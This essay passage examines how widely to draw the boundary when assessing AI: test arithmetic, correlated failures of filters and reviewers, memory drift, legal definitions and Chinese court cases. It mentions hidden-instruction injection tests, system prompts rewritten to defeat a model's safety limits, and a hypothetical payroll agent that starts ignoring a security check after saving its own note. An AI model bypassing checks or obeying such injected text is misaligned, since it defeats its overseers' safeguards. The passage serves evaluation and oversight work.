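| | Model | Model with scaffold and safeguards | That system with its users and overseers | The whole with its organisation and affected public |
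|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Multiplies with every optional part | Adds people's working time | Months of study at a single company |
| Repeatability | Good, apart from random variation in answers | Worse, since tools and websites change | Worse still, since people learn and tire | No second trial under the same conditions |
| Comparing models | Direct | Only with the same scaffold | Only with similar reviewers too | Hardly possible |
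| Locating a fault | One suspect | Needs a log of every step | Also needs a record of what the reviewer saw | Several explanations usually fit |
| Realism | Low | Moderate | High, if people do their normal work | Highest |
| Access for outsiders | Often open to any paying customer | Needs the company's settings and a test copy | Needs its staff | Needs its managers and internal records |
| What ends the evidence | New parameters | Also a new prompt, tool, filter or memory entry | Also new staff or new habits | Also new suppliers, rules or customers |

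Comparing models is harder when their scaffolds differ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 agent runs from a public leaderboard with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Only nine of the models appear on all nine benchmarks, and many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because agent evaluations are expensive. A statistician can partly separate the model's effect from the scaffold's where the combinations overlap, but a buyer cannot do this with only two scores from two different scaffolds.

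A wide test is more likely to expose a failure but less likely to show its cause. If the payroll agent leaks a password, the fault may lie in the model, a tool's output, the filter or an old note in memory. Logs show which of these were involved, but to find out which one caused the leak, the company has to rerun the task several times, changing one part at a time.

Narrow tests are convenient because they leave out everything that happens between a model's output and any resulting harm. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a survey of the measures used in AI ethics evaluations, found that most target isolated components, particularly the model or its outputs. It found no case of anyone tracing such a measurement to a harm that users experienced. Component tests can still point to hazards, but none of the surveyed work showed how well they predict harm.

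Secrecy also limits what outsiders can test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for test facilities that would ideally hide the model's parameters from the evaluator and the choice of tests from the developer. Such facilities would help with assessments of models but less with wider scopes, because a company can't hide its reviewers' working habits from someone who has come to study them.

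### The price of 360 configurations

Suppose the payroll agent can run with any of 3 models, 4 system prompts, 5 tool sets, 2 output filters and 3 review rules (all invented numbers). That makes 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 360 configurations. For each one, the company wants to be 95% confident that the agent leaks a password in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.

Statisticians use the rule of three for this: after n independent runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the rate at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

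(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 0.001 the exact answer is 2,995 runs, or roughly 3,000.

The company therefore needs 1.08 million failure-free runs to cover all 360 configurations. The number grows with the scope. Testing the three models alone takes 9,000 runs. Including prompts, tool sets and filters raises this to 360,000 runs across 120 configurations, and including the three review rules triples both numbers.

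Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 1.08 million runs would cost about $2 million. But prices vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for one agent on eight benchmarks, though a single benchmark can cost up to $2,829 with a leading model. The reviewers would cost more than the computing. If each run takes a reviewer ten minutes (another invented number), the total is 180,000 hours, or about a hundred people working for a year.

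Even this testing could misjudge some configurations. If all 360 had a true failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks, about 18 would still show no failures by chance. A configuration that leaks a password only once in 10,000 tasks, ten times better than required, would show at least one leak in about a quarter of such tests, and the company would need more runs to clear it.

A company that uses one configuration needs only 3,000 runs, which would cost about $5,500 and take 500 hours to review. A supplier that wants to vouch for every combination its customers might choose would need far more runs, money and review time.

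The rule of three also depends on how the testers pick the tasks. Running the same 100 bug reports thirty times each does not give 3,000 independent runs. Each kind of task must also come up as often in the test as it does in real use, a condition that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets out for conventional software. An attacker can try one hidden instruction after another until one works, rather than picking tasks at random, so a bound for ordinary bug reports is of little use for estimating the risk from an attack.

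Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied similar arithmetic to eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough to test for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Better attacks can help more than extra prompts. In Kaur's illustrative figures, one failure of an attack that works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that cause no harm.

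### Errors that both checks miss

Testing each part separately is cheaper, but the assessor then has to work out how the parts perform together. The usual way is to multiply. Suppose the model errs in 2% of tasks, the filter catches 90% of errors and the reviewer catches 80% of the rest (invented numbers again). The share of tasks in which an error gets past both is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

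The company would normally get the 90% and the 80% from separate tests, in which the filter and the reviewer each face a broad sample of the model's errors. Multiplying the rates is correct only if the reviewer also catches 80% of the errors the filter misses, and those may well be harder to spot. A password split across two lines, for instance, can get past both the filter's pattern and the reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 20% of what the filter missed, the result is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.0016, or 0.16%, four times the earlier result.

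Both results fit the same separate tests. In 10,000 tasks the model makes 200 errors, of which the filter catches 180 and misses 20.

| | Reviewer's catches among the filter's 180 | Reviewer's catches among the other 20 | Reviewer's score when tested alone | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer equally good on both groups | 144 | 16 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 4 |
| Reviewer weak where the filter is weak | 156 | 4 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 16 |

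The rows differ in which errors the reviewer catches, and separate tests measure only how many. Larger separate tests would measure the 90% and the 80% more precisely, but the number of errors that get past both checks could still be anywhere from 0 to 20. The company has to send the same errors through both checks and count how many remain. It can save time by planting 200 known errors instead of waiting for 10,000 real tasks to produce them. About 20 would get past the filter, and a reviewer who catches 4 of those is easy to tell from one who catches 16. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own for the count to be of much use.

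Checks tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions. Both judges missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A judge paired with fixed rules came close to the rate expected under independence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the LHC particle accelerator, notes that different kinds of barrier can support independence but do not guarantee it.

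When there are many layers, whether their failures are independent can make an enormous difference. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always coincide, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

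An assessor can combine separate tests without assuming independence, but the resulting claim is much weaker. Suppose a permission check and a network block can each prevent a leak alone, and each passes all 1,500 of its tests. By the rule of three, each fails less than once in 500 attempts. If the failures are independent, multiplying these rates gives 1 in 250,000. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system*, add the tests together instead. The 3,000 tests then support a claim of 1 in 1,000, even if both barriers fail on exactly the same attempts.

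Steps that follow one another raise a similar problem. Testers sometimes divide a dangerous task into milestones and run the agent a few times from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a test establishes if the agent never succeeds. With four milestones and ten failed runs at each, testers can say with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. This assumes that every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

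Whether an agent keeps its progress depends largely on its memory and saved files, so tests of the bare model cannot show which figure applies. The calculation also assumes that, whatever has happened before, the agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the milestone tests do not check it.

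### How soon the evidence expires

Evidence about a model stays valid as long as the supplier provides the same parameters. Customers may not notice when the parameters change. Yang requested one model and received another version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a record of which model had answered each call.

Evidence about an agent with memory can become invalid even if nobody changes the system. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from Western military organisations. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices about the test article (the object under test). One is that evidence remains valid until someone declares a change to the system. They argue that an agent that keeps memory is not the same test article a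 week later.

In one scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the surrounding sea for a group of warships and passes it from one watch to the next, without distinguishing its own inferences from observations. The officer who takes over gets an agent whose behaviour depends on inferences it made after testing. The software version is the same, so nothing prompts a new test. The navy could freeze the agent's memory in its tested state, but it would then lose the continuity between watches that it wanted the agent for.

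The payroll agent could change in the same way. Suppose it passes its 3,000 runs on Monday. On Wednesday it saves a note that a slow security check "usually fails for no reason", and ignores that check from then on. On Friday the model, prompt, tools and filter are unchanged, but Monday's runs tested the agent without the note.

Richard and colleagues inferred this problem from how agents and test methods work, and ran no tests. Their "week" is an illustration, because they did not measure how quickly a real agent's behaviour drifts. An agent whose scaffold clears its memory after every task would not have this problem.

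Richard and colleagues suggest detecting such drift with a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with its model, settings and memory as they were when tested. Testers regularly give the twin a sample of the live agent's tasks and compare the results. They first need to know how much two runs of an identical agent differ, or they may mistake chance for drift. Richard and colleagues do not say how large a difference should lead to new tests.

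Some of the old evidence still applies after a deliberate change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays old logs under the new rules. If the payroll company tightens its permissions, the logs remain valid for tasks in which the new rules would have allowed every command. They also record what happened in other tasks until a new rule would have stopped them. But if a new rule refuses a command and lets the agent try something else, the logs don't record what it would try.

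In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 7,200 logged episodes were not enough to decide on either of two such rules. The researchers settled both decisions by going back to saved states and rerunning only the episodes that each rule would have interrupted, which took half as many agent calls as a live test. This works only if nothing else has changed, so an unannounced update to the model or a tool can make the old logs misleading.

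### Components first, then their interfaces

A compromise between narrow and wide scopes is to assess each component under written assumptions about its use, then test the interfaces between components once the system is assembled. Car parts suppliers already develop some parts without knowing which vehicle they will go into. In the payroll example, the supplier could state that its test results hold only for a named version of the model, and only if the buyer keeps passwords out of the text the model reads. The buyer then checks whether its product meets these conditions. If its scaffold pastes whole configuration files into the prompt, passwords included, the buyer has to change the scaffold or repeat the tests.

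Some parts of an AI system are hard to assess alone. Testers can run a filter on stored examples, but the effect of a system prompt depends on the model it is used with, so it makes more sense to treat the prompt and the model as one component.

For the assembled system, Richard and colleagues recommend altering the messages that pass between components, inserting known faults to see how far they spread, and attacking the whole assembly. They cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The payroll company could run several tests of this kind:

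- hide an instruction in a bug report and see whether it leads to a tool request;
- cut off the filter's reply and see whether the changed code goes through anyway;
- plant errors and count how many get past both the filter and the reviewer.

Because measured results vary between configurations, testing one does not show that the others are safe. Richard and colleagues suggest choosing test configurations that efficiently cover the possible combinations. For the payroll agent, 20 of the 360 configurations are enough to include every pair of settings at least once, which reduces the number of runs from 1.08 million to 60,000. This will miss a fault that appears only when three settings combine, and nobody has established how common such faults are in AI agents.

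The middle course fails when an assumption of use is wrong and nobody checks it. It can also fail when two components share a weakness that does not pass through the interface between them. If the company uses the same model to write code and to review it, both components may overlook the same flaw, even though every message between them is correct. The company would find this only by tracing the same errors through both components.

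Another difficulty is that nobody can specify some interfaces in advance, because agents often send each other free text and some can add tools after testing ends. In another military scenario, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for one operation. Each plan may be sound on its own, but the plans may assume different positions for the same forces, and testers can find this contradiction only by putting the plans together. Even then, random variation may hide a problem. Richard and colleagues cite work in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the differences between repeated runs.

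The agent may also change faster than the company can test it. At ten minutes of review per run, 3,000 runs would take one reviewer about three months. If the agent's memory changes its behaviour every week, the result will apply to an agent the company no longer has. The company would then have to restrict what the agent remembers, hire more reviewers or accept a weaker bound.

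## What laws, standards and official reports count as the system

The payroll company can decide how wide an assessment it can afford, but the law determines how its product is classified. Laws attach duties to both "AI models" and "AI systems", and those duties may fall on different firms. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected the definitions in use and found that they often leave the boundary between the two unclear.

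Researchers searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appears within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, including key texts from the European Union, the United States and China. The two searches produced 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

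These totals overstate the variety of definitions, because Sun and colleagues did not remove those that turned up in both searches, and many official definitions repeat or paraphrase an older one. The academic search covered only English, and the team read only previews and excerpts of some international standards because the full texts cost money. Still, "model" is clearly the less developed term, and European law now gives the makers of models their own duties.

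### From a textbook to a statute

Sun and colleagues trace most official definitions back to the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook describes an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. The agent's "model" is its knowledge of how the world works. The model predicts what would happen after each possible action, and a different part of the agent chooses what to do. Today's language models don't fit this description well, because developers rely on them to make that choice.

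The textbook's scheme reached governments through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes widely copied principles on AI. In 2019 the OECD described an AI system as sensors that take in information, operational logic that turns it into outputs, and actuators that use the outputs to act on the world. It still defined a model as a representation of the environment. In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model", although its text still described a model as a representation. By 2024 a single OECD memorandum contained five descriptions of a model, including a core component of a system, a representation, and any function that turns inputs into outputs.

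The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and the EU AI Act of 2024 all draw on the OECD's work. The draft Act also influenced the OECD, which revised its definition of an AI system with the draft in mind.

The 2019 scheme also left it unclear whether people count as part of an AI system. A program that calculates credit scores has no actuator of its own, so the bank employee who grants or refuses the loan fills that role. The OECD's diagram allowed sensors and actuators to be human, so on one reading the employee is part of the AI system. On a stricter reading, the program alone is not an AI system. Neither reading matches what most people mean by the term.

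The OECD could accept such a loose definition because its definitions were not binding. It stated in 2024 that its definition of a system "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility". European lawmakers then used nearly the same wording in a statute that has to assign legal obligations.

### A line around the trained parameters

Sun and colleagues propose a firmer distinction between models and systems for AI built on neural networks. They define a model as trained parameters and their architecture, where the architecture is the full specification of the calculations that turn inputs into outputs. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. The table applies this distinction to the payroll agent.

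| Item | Part of the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Training sets their values, which then usually stay fixed |
| Architecture | Yes | The weights produce nothing without it |
| Fine-tuning adapter (a small set of extra trained parameters attached to the model) | Yes | It adjusts the model's parameters and does nothing alone |
| System prompt | No | It is text that the model receives |
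| Store of documents for retrieval (looking up text to add to the prompt) | No, but part of the system if the company builds it in | It holds data |
| Temperature (a setting that affects which word the model picks) | No | It is a setting, which anyone in charge of the product can change |
| Filter made of fixed rules | No | It has no trained parameters |
| Filter produced by training | In some cases | It has trained parameters of its own |

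The last row is hard to classify because Sun and colleagues allow that a trained filter may be part of the model when they sort the components, but treat filters as parts of the system when they discuss European law. Under another of their rules, several trained parts make up one model if they produce a single inference together and cannot do so separately. A filter that recognises passwords works without the language model, so it is better to call it a second model inside the same system. Sun and colleagues also say that a component which merely fetches data is not a model, but many retrieval tools use a small trained network to find relevant documents, and that network would meet their definition of one. The payroll company may therefore be running three models (the language model, the filter and the retrieval network) even if it bought only one.

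The main advantage of this line is that a regulator can apply it by inspecting files. But it depends on how a product is built, and two products built differently can behave alike. Suppose the company wants its agent to list untested assumptions for the reviewer. It can write that into the system prompt, which changes the system, or train an adapter on examples, which changes the model. The reviewer might not notice any difference. A rule that required new tests only after a change to "the model" would leave the effects of a new system prompt untested. Those effects were large for one model in the experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues.

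Sun and colleagues leave open whether the system includes the tools an agent can call or only the software that connects the agent to them. For the payroll agent, the answer determines whether the assessment covers the live database. They do not mention people in their definition of a system, so the human reviewer is part of the environment. The definition matches the second of the four scopes described earlier, the model with its scaffold and safeguards.

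### A criminal trial about a system prompt

Sun and colleagues test their boundary on three disputes. The clearest concerns AlienChat, a Chinese app launched in 2023 that let users talk to invented companions. Its makers had not trained the language model behind it. According to El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026), the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid, and took in 3.63 million yuan (about 445,000 euros). Police experts examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, from 141 users, as obscene. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted the two defendants of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

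The defendants argued that the ability to write sexual text was inherent in the language model and that their app merely exposed it. etnet's *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026) reports that their lawyers also said the defendants had changed the system prompt to make the companions more lifelike, and that the chats were private exchanges the user and the AI had created together. The court disagreed, finding that the defendants had written and altered the system prompt to get past the model's moral limits, had designed the app to keep producing such content, and had substantive control over its output.

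By Sun and colleagues' definitions, the cause lay in the system but outside the model. They write that these definitions would lead to the court's conclusion, though they add that the main benefit would be clearer analysis of the evidence. The second claim is safer. If the defendants had achieved the same effect by training an adapter, the change would have been inside the model. They would still have had just as much control over the output, and it is hard to see why the court should have acquitted them. The definitions help locate a change, but deciding who is responsible for it takes a further argument.

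Chinese prosecutors and courts disagreed about what the defendants had done. Liu (2026) reports in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, for the Beijing News, that prosecutors charged them with disseminating obscene material, but the district court convicted them of producing it. On 3 December 2026 an appeal court in Shanghai kept both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating. (Liu learned the outcome from a defendant's family.) The two verbs suggest different views of the app's role. If the model and the user write the text, the app only passes it on, but a developer who shaped the writing in advance can count as a producer. The district court had accepted that private chats do not circulate in the usual sense, so the appeal court went further by adding dissemination.

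A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, dealt more directly with the user's part. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利* (2026) describes six people who rewrote system prompts to defeat a model's safety limits, then charged users for sexual chats and pictures. The service produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. The defendants pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants substantive control. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

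Control also guides the rules for AI disputes that China's Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026. The rules are based on civil and related law, so they do not govern criminal cases like the two above. According to Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026), a law firm's summary, judges must divide responsibility among developers, providers and users based on what each of them did, including how far each took part, what precautions it took and how much it earned. In one reported case, a search platform was liable for defamation because it had placed false generated text beside the claimant's photograph. In another, a provider that had clearly warned of its model's limitations was not liable. Judges can reason this way without a precise definition of "model", but they need good evidence about who configured what. A developer that denies infringing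 someone's rights must produce records of its training data and training process.

### Personal data in a model and in a database

The other two disputes concern personal data, and this account of both follows Sun and colleagues. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying model. OpenAI added notices and ways for users to exercise their rights, and the service returned to Italy in April. The authority later fined the company 15 million euros.

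The order applied to the service, but the disputed data had already helped to set the model's parameters. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated such data. OpenAI ran both the model and the service, so the order at least went to the right company. The payroll company would find such an order harder to carry out. It could switch off its agent and delete its stored documents, but it could not remove one person's details from parameters that belong to its supplier. Sun and colleagues assign training data to the model, and data that a product looks up while running to the system. A regulator can use this distinction to identify which firm is able to comply. It is still unclear what the supplier should do when nobody can remove the data selectively.

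Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of faces from public websites. Its software converts each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares a new photograph with a database of these lists. By 2024 the database held more than 50 billion images. Clearview argued that the recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the data. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union also treated the two separately. It barred Clearview from giving database access to most private organisations in the United States, and to anyone in Illinois for five years, but allowed it to sell the algorithm alone. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia instead concluded that the embeddings were biometric data about identifiable people, and Clearview could no longer operate there.

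Sun and colleagues concede that differences in privacy law mainly explain these outcomes, so the case is weak evidence that better definitions would have made a difference. But it shows that a legal remedy can separate a product's algorithm from its database. The algorithm cannot identify anyone until its buyer connects a database, and that database may contain different people, photographed under different conditions. Tests of the original product would not show how accurate the new combination is or whom it might harm.

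### Duties for models and duties for systems in the EU

The EU AI Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that models are essential components of systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and providers of high-risk AI systems. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

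The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. If the payroll company sold its coding agent to other firms, the supplier would be the provider of the model, the payroll company would be the provider of the system, and the buyers would be deployers of the system.

These roles can change when a firm modifies the product. A firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and a firm that modifies a general-purpose model and markets the result may become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggested that this may happen when the modification uses a third of the computing power used for the original training. Sun and colleagues object that computing power is a poor measure of a modification's effects, since a small amount of further training can remove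 a model's safety behaviour. An adapter for the payroll agent would stay far below the threshold even if it removed every refusal the model had learned.

Other scholars have suggested judging a modification by the change in behaviour it causes, or by its type. Hacker and Holweg take the second approach, treating system prompts as insubstantial modifications and jailbreaking as a substantial one, but the AlienChat prompt was both a system prompt and a jailbreak. Sun and colleagues argue that all such tests are premature, because nobody can say whether a model has changed without first defining what the model is.

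In practice, the Act's duties for models extend well beyond the trained parameters. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps model providers comply, lists filtering of inputs and outputs, staged access and tools for downstream firms among suitable safety measures. All of these fall on the system side of the line Sun and colleagues draw between model and system. For evaluations, the Code asks providers to account for scaffolds, tools and how they expect others to integrate the model into products. A provider therefore cannot meet its duties for the model by testing the parameters alone. This is sensible, because the most dangerous use of a model is likely to involve good software around it.

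Sun and colleagues consider a supplier to be a provider of a model even if it sells the model with a filter and a system prompt and calls the whole package a model. The way developers use the words "model" and "system" does little to clarify the distinction. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and has published "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters in the product. Sun and colleagues support a proposal that every provider should state in its documentation exactly what it counts as its model. The payroll company could then check whether the filter used in the supplier's tests is the one it is getting.

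### Four tools on one recruitment platform

For companies that use AI, the harder question is often where one system stops and the next begins. The appliedAI Institute, which offers training on the Act, describes an employer whose recruitment platform has four AI features:

| Feature | Who supplies it | Treatment under the Act if it stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of CVs | The platform's vendor | High-risk |
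| Analysis of video interviews | Another firm, through the vendor's platform | High-risk |
| Assistant that drafts interview notes | The employer itself | Transparency duties |
| Dashboard that summarises candidates' feedback | A further vendor | Low risk |

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. If each feature is a separate system, two of the four are high-risk. If the whole platform is one system, its purpose is recruitment, which is probably high-risk, and all four features would fall under the strictest rules. An employer that draws the line too broadly may apply those rules to a feedback dashboard and take on a provider's duties for tools it only uses. If it draws the line too narrowly, it may overlook a high-risk part and fail to meet its obligations. The institute does not estimate how large the consequences of either mistake would be. It advises companies to write down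 and justify their boundaries, and to make sure their contracts assign each duty to someone.

The institute mentions only in passing one risk in this example, which is that the note-drafting assistant can repeat errors from the two high-risk tools whose data it uses. If the CV screener wrongly marks an applicant as lacking a qualification, the assistant may repeat the mistake in fluent notes, and a recruiter may take the notes for independent confirmation. The assistant looks harmless when assessed alone, because it summarised its input correctly. An employer that treats the four features as separate systems should at least test the data that passes between them, as the previous section recommended for components in general.

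A boundary that is too wide costs the employer money, but when it is too narrow, some of the harm falls on rejected applicants, who may never learn that the software played a role. Employers therefore have a reason to prefer a boundary that is too narrow, which is an argument for making them publish their justification instead of only filing it.

### Whether users are part of the system

Legal definitions leave users out of the system. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, also left them out. Its definition of a system covers a model and the technical components combined with it. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology replied within days in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), arguing that neither AI nor safety can be described properly in technical terms alone.

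Dobbe works in system safety, the engineering tradition of Leveson, whose handbook with Thomas supplied several definitions used earlier. In that tradition, safety is a property of a system, meaning a set of things that act together towards a common goal. Dobbe's system includes the model, the software that runs it, the interface, operators, users, the people the system makes decisions about, and the wider organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of the model. Dobbe goes further and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

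Dobbe finds some support in the report he criticises. It concluded that existing assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. This does not surprise Dobbe, since technical measures are not meant to deal with context. Although the report defines the system narrowly, it describes system safety as an approach that covers organisational structures and human factors as well as hardware and software. Dobbe welcomes this passage but complains that the executive summary omits it.

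There is a good case for defining the system narrowly and still studying its users as part of the deployment context. A developer can list a product's technical parts, give the list a version number and hand it to an assessor. It can't do this with users, especially before release, when most of them are unknown. If users were part of the system, the same software would become a different system with every customer, and applying one customer's test results to another would always need justification. The law also needs separate terms for the system and for the people who have duties regarding it. The credit-scoring example was confusing because a bank employee might have counted as a component.

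This answers Dobbe's objection to the vocabulary, but he also objects to how people use the definition. Suppose the payroll agent passes every technical test, but its human reviewer, who gets sixty changes a day, approves them unread. By the narrow definition, "the system passed" is true, but a manager who reads it will probably assume that the product is safe to use, which nobody has shown. The narrow definition does no harm if the assessor also states which assumptions about the reviewer the result depends on. For a hazard analysis, which aims to find out how a loss could happen, Dobbe's wider definition is the better starting point because it includes the reviewer from the beginning.

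### Singapore's advice on testing a product

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026) gives in-house and outside testers practical guidance on what to reproduce when they test a product. It treats the system as the complete product built around a model, including its guardrails, retrieval, tools and any cooperating agents. The same weakness can cause different harm depending on what is built around the model. If a bare model makes things up, it may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay out the wrong refund or claim to have made a payment that it never made.

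Under the guidance, evaluators should access the product the same way its users do, with the same tools, services and filters in place. The test should include any memory of earlier sessions that could influence behaviour. Connections to outside tools should work as they do in real use, even if a stand-in supplies the replies, and the test setup should be isolated enough not to affect live systems. For the payroll agent, this means a copy of the database behind the real permission checks, and saved notes from earlier repairs. The notes make the agent harder to test, but the company's engineers use it with them.

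The institute wants test tasks to resemble real ones. For a product that writes up medical consultations, evaluators should use summaries of consultations, because they would learn little from multiple-choice questions. The institute also wants tests to represent a range of users, including some with bad intentions. Evaluators simulate these users by varying the wording and supposed author of each prompt, and nobody observes how real people respond to the answers. The guidance asks for human experts mainly to grade results and check test data. It falls in the second of the four scopes, and a company that followed all of it would still not know how many faults its reviewer catches.

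Scoring depends on how much freedom the agent has. If the company has fixed a sequence of steps, the evaluator can check whether the agent followed it. If the agent chooses its own steps, the evaluator needs a different measure, such as whether the agent updated the right file, because strictly comparing steps would penalise a correct repair made in an unexpected way. The institute also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it reports having done, which is useful wherever a reviewer relies on the agent's own summary.

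The institute offers no general pass mark. Evaluators should name the failures that are never acceptable, and repair and retest the product whenever one occurs. They can judge other failures by comparing the product with its previous version, human performance or similar products. When a product falls short, testing single components and studying the logs can show whether a leak began in a tool or at the output, and so which safeguard to repair. A few hundred tests will usually miss a rare failure, as the arithmetic in the previous section implies, so evaluators also have to report how many tests they ran.

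The institute admits that results from different deployments are hard to compare. This is because each evaluator follows the advice to reproduce local conditions. The institute calls for shared reporting standards and for benchmarks in fields such as health care, law and finance. A report that lists the tools, filters, memory and permissions present in the test would at least let another company see how much its own product differs from the one assessed.

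## How other safety-critical fields draw the boundary

Engineers who design chemical plants, trains and cars are as free to choose a system boundary as AI assessors are, and they have developed rules for choosing it. Nancy Leveson (2011) gives the most general rule in *Engineering a Safer World*. She calls the choice arbitrary but argues that the most useful boundary encloses the conditions related to an accident over which the designer has some control, because designers can remove or limit a hazard only if it lies in something they design.

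### A chemical plant and an automatic door

For a chemical plant that handles a toxic gas, Leveson draws the boundary around the plant and defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals, rather than as the death of nearby residents. The designers control the design of the plant, but whether a release kills anyone also depends on the wind, where people live and how well the local authorities have prepared for an emergency, none of which the designers control.

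This definition is also more stable over time. A company may build its plant far from any town, and people may then move closer because they work there or because the land is cheap. The designers' task is still to keep the gas in, although a leak would now kill more people.

The designers still have a duty to the people outside the boundary. They must give the authorities the information needed to plan for an emergency. Leveson adds that somebody should also analyse the larger sociotechnical system, which includes measures that plant designers cannot take, such as zoning rules that keep homes away, evacuation plans and medical treatment. Several parties may share responsibility for a hazard. For instance, the designers create the features that prevent a release, while a government agency approves and inspects them.

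The wider analysis can also save money. Engineers might control a launch hazard by changing the spacecraft, the launch site, the launch procedures or the control system. If they look only at the spacecraft, they may have to compromise its design heavily when a small change elsewhere would have been enough. Likewise, if the payroll company assessed only the model, it could spend months trying to get the model to keep a database password secret, without considering that it could store the password where the agent can't read it.

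Leveson's second example is an automatic door. If the door is considered alone, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. In a building, people must also be able to get out during a fire, so a reasonable requirement is that the door opens on request. On a train, the same mechanism with the same requirement creates a hazard, because a passenger could open the door while the train is moving at full speed between stations.

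Leveson lists six hazards for the train door, two of which create conflicting requirements. The door must not open away from a platform, but passengers must be able to leave between stations in an emergency. The designers have to resolve this conflict, and they would never discover it by testing the door on a workbench. Leveson concludes that engineers must identify hazards by working down from the larger system, because they can't work them out from a component's behaviour alone.

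The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* examines driving automation in a generic 40-foot city bus. Many basic hazards were the same as in other vehicles, but the way buses operate added new ones, which called for additional safety measures.

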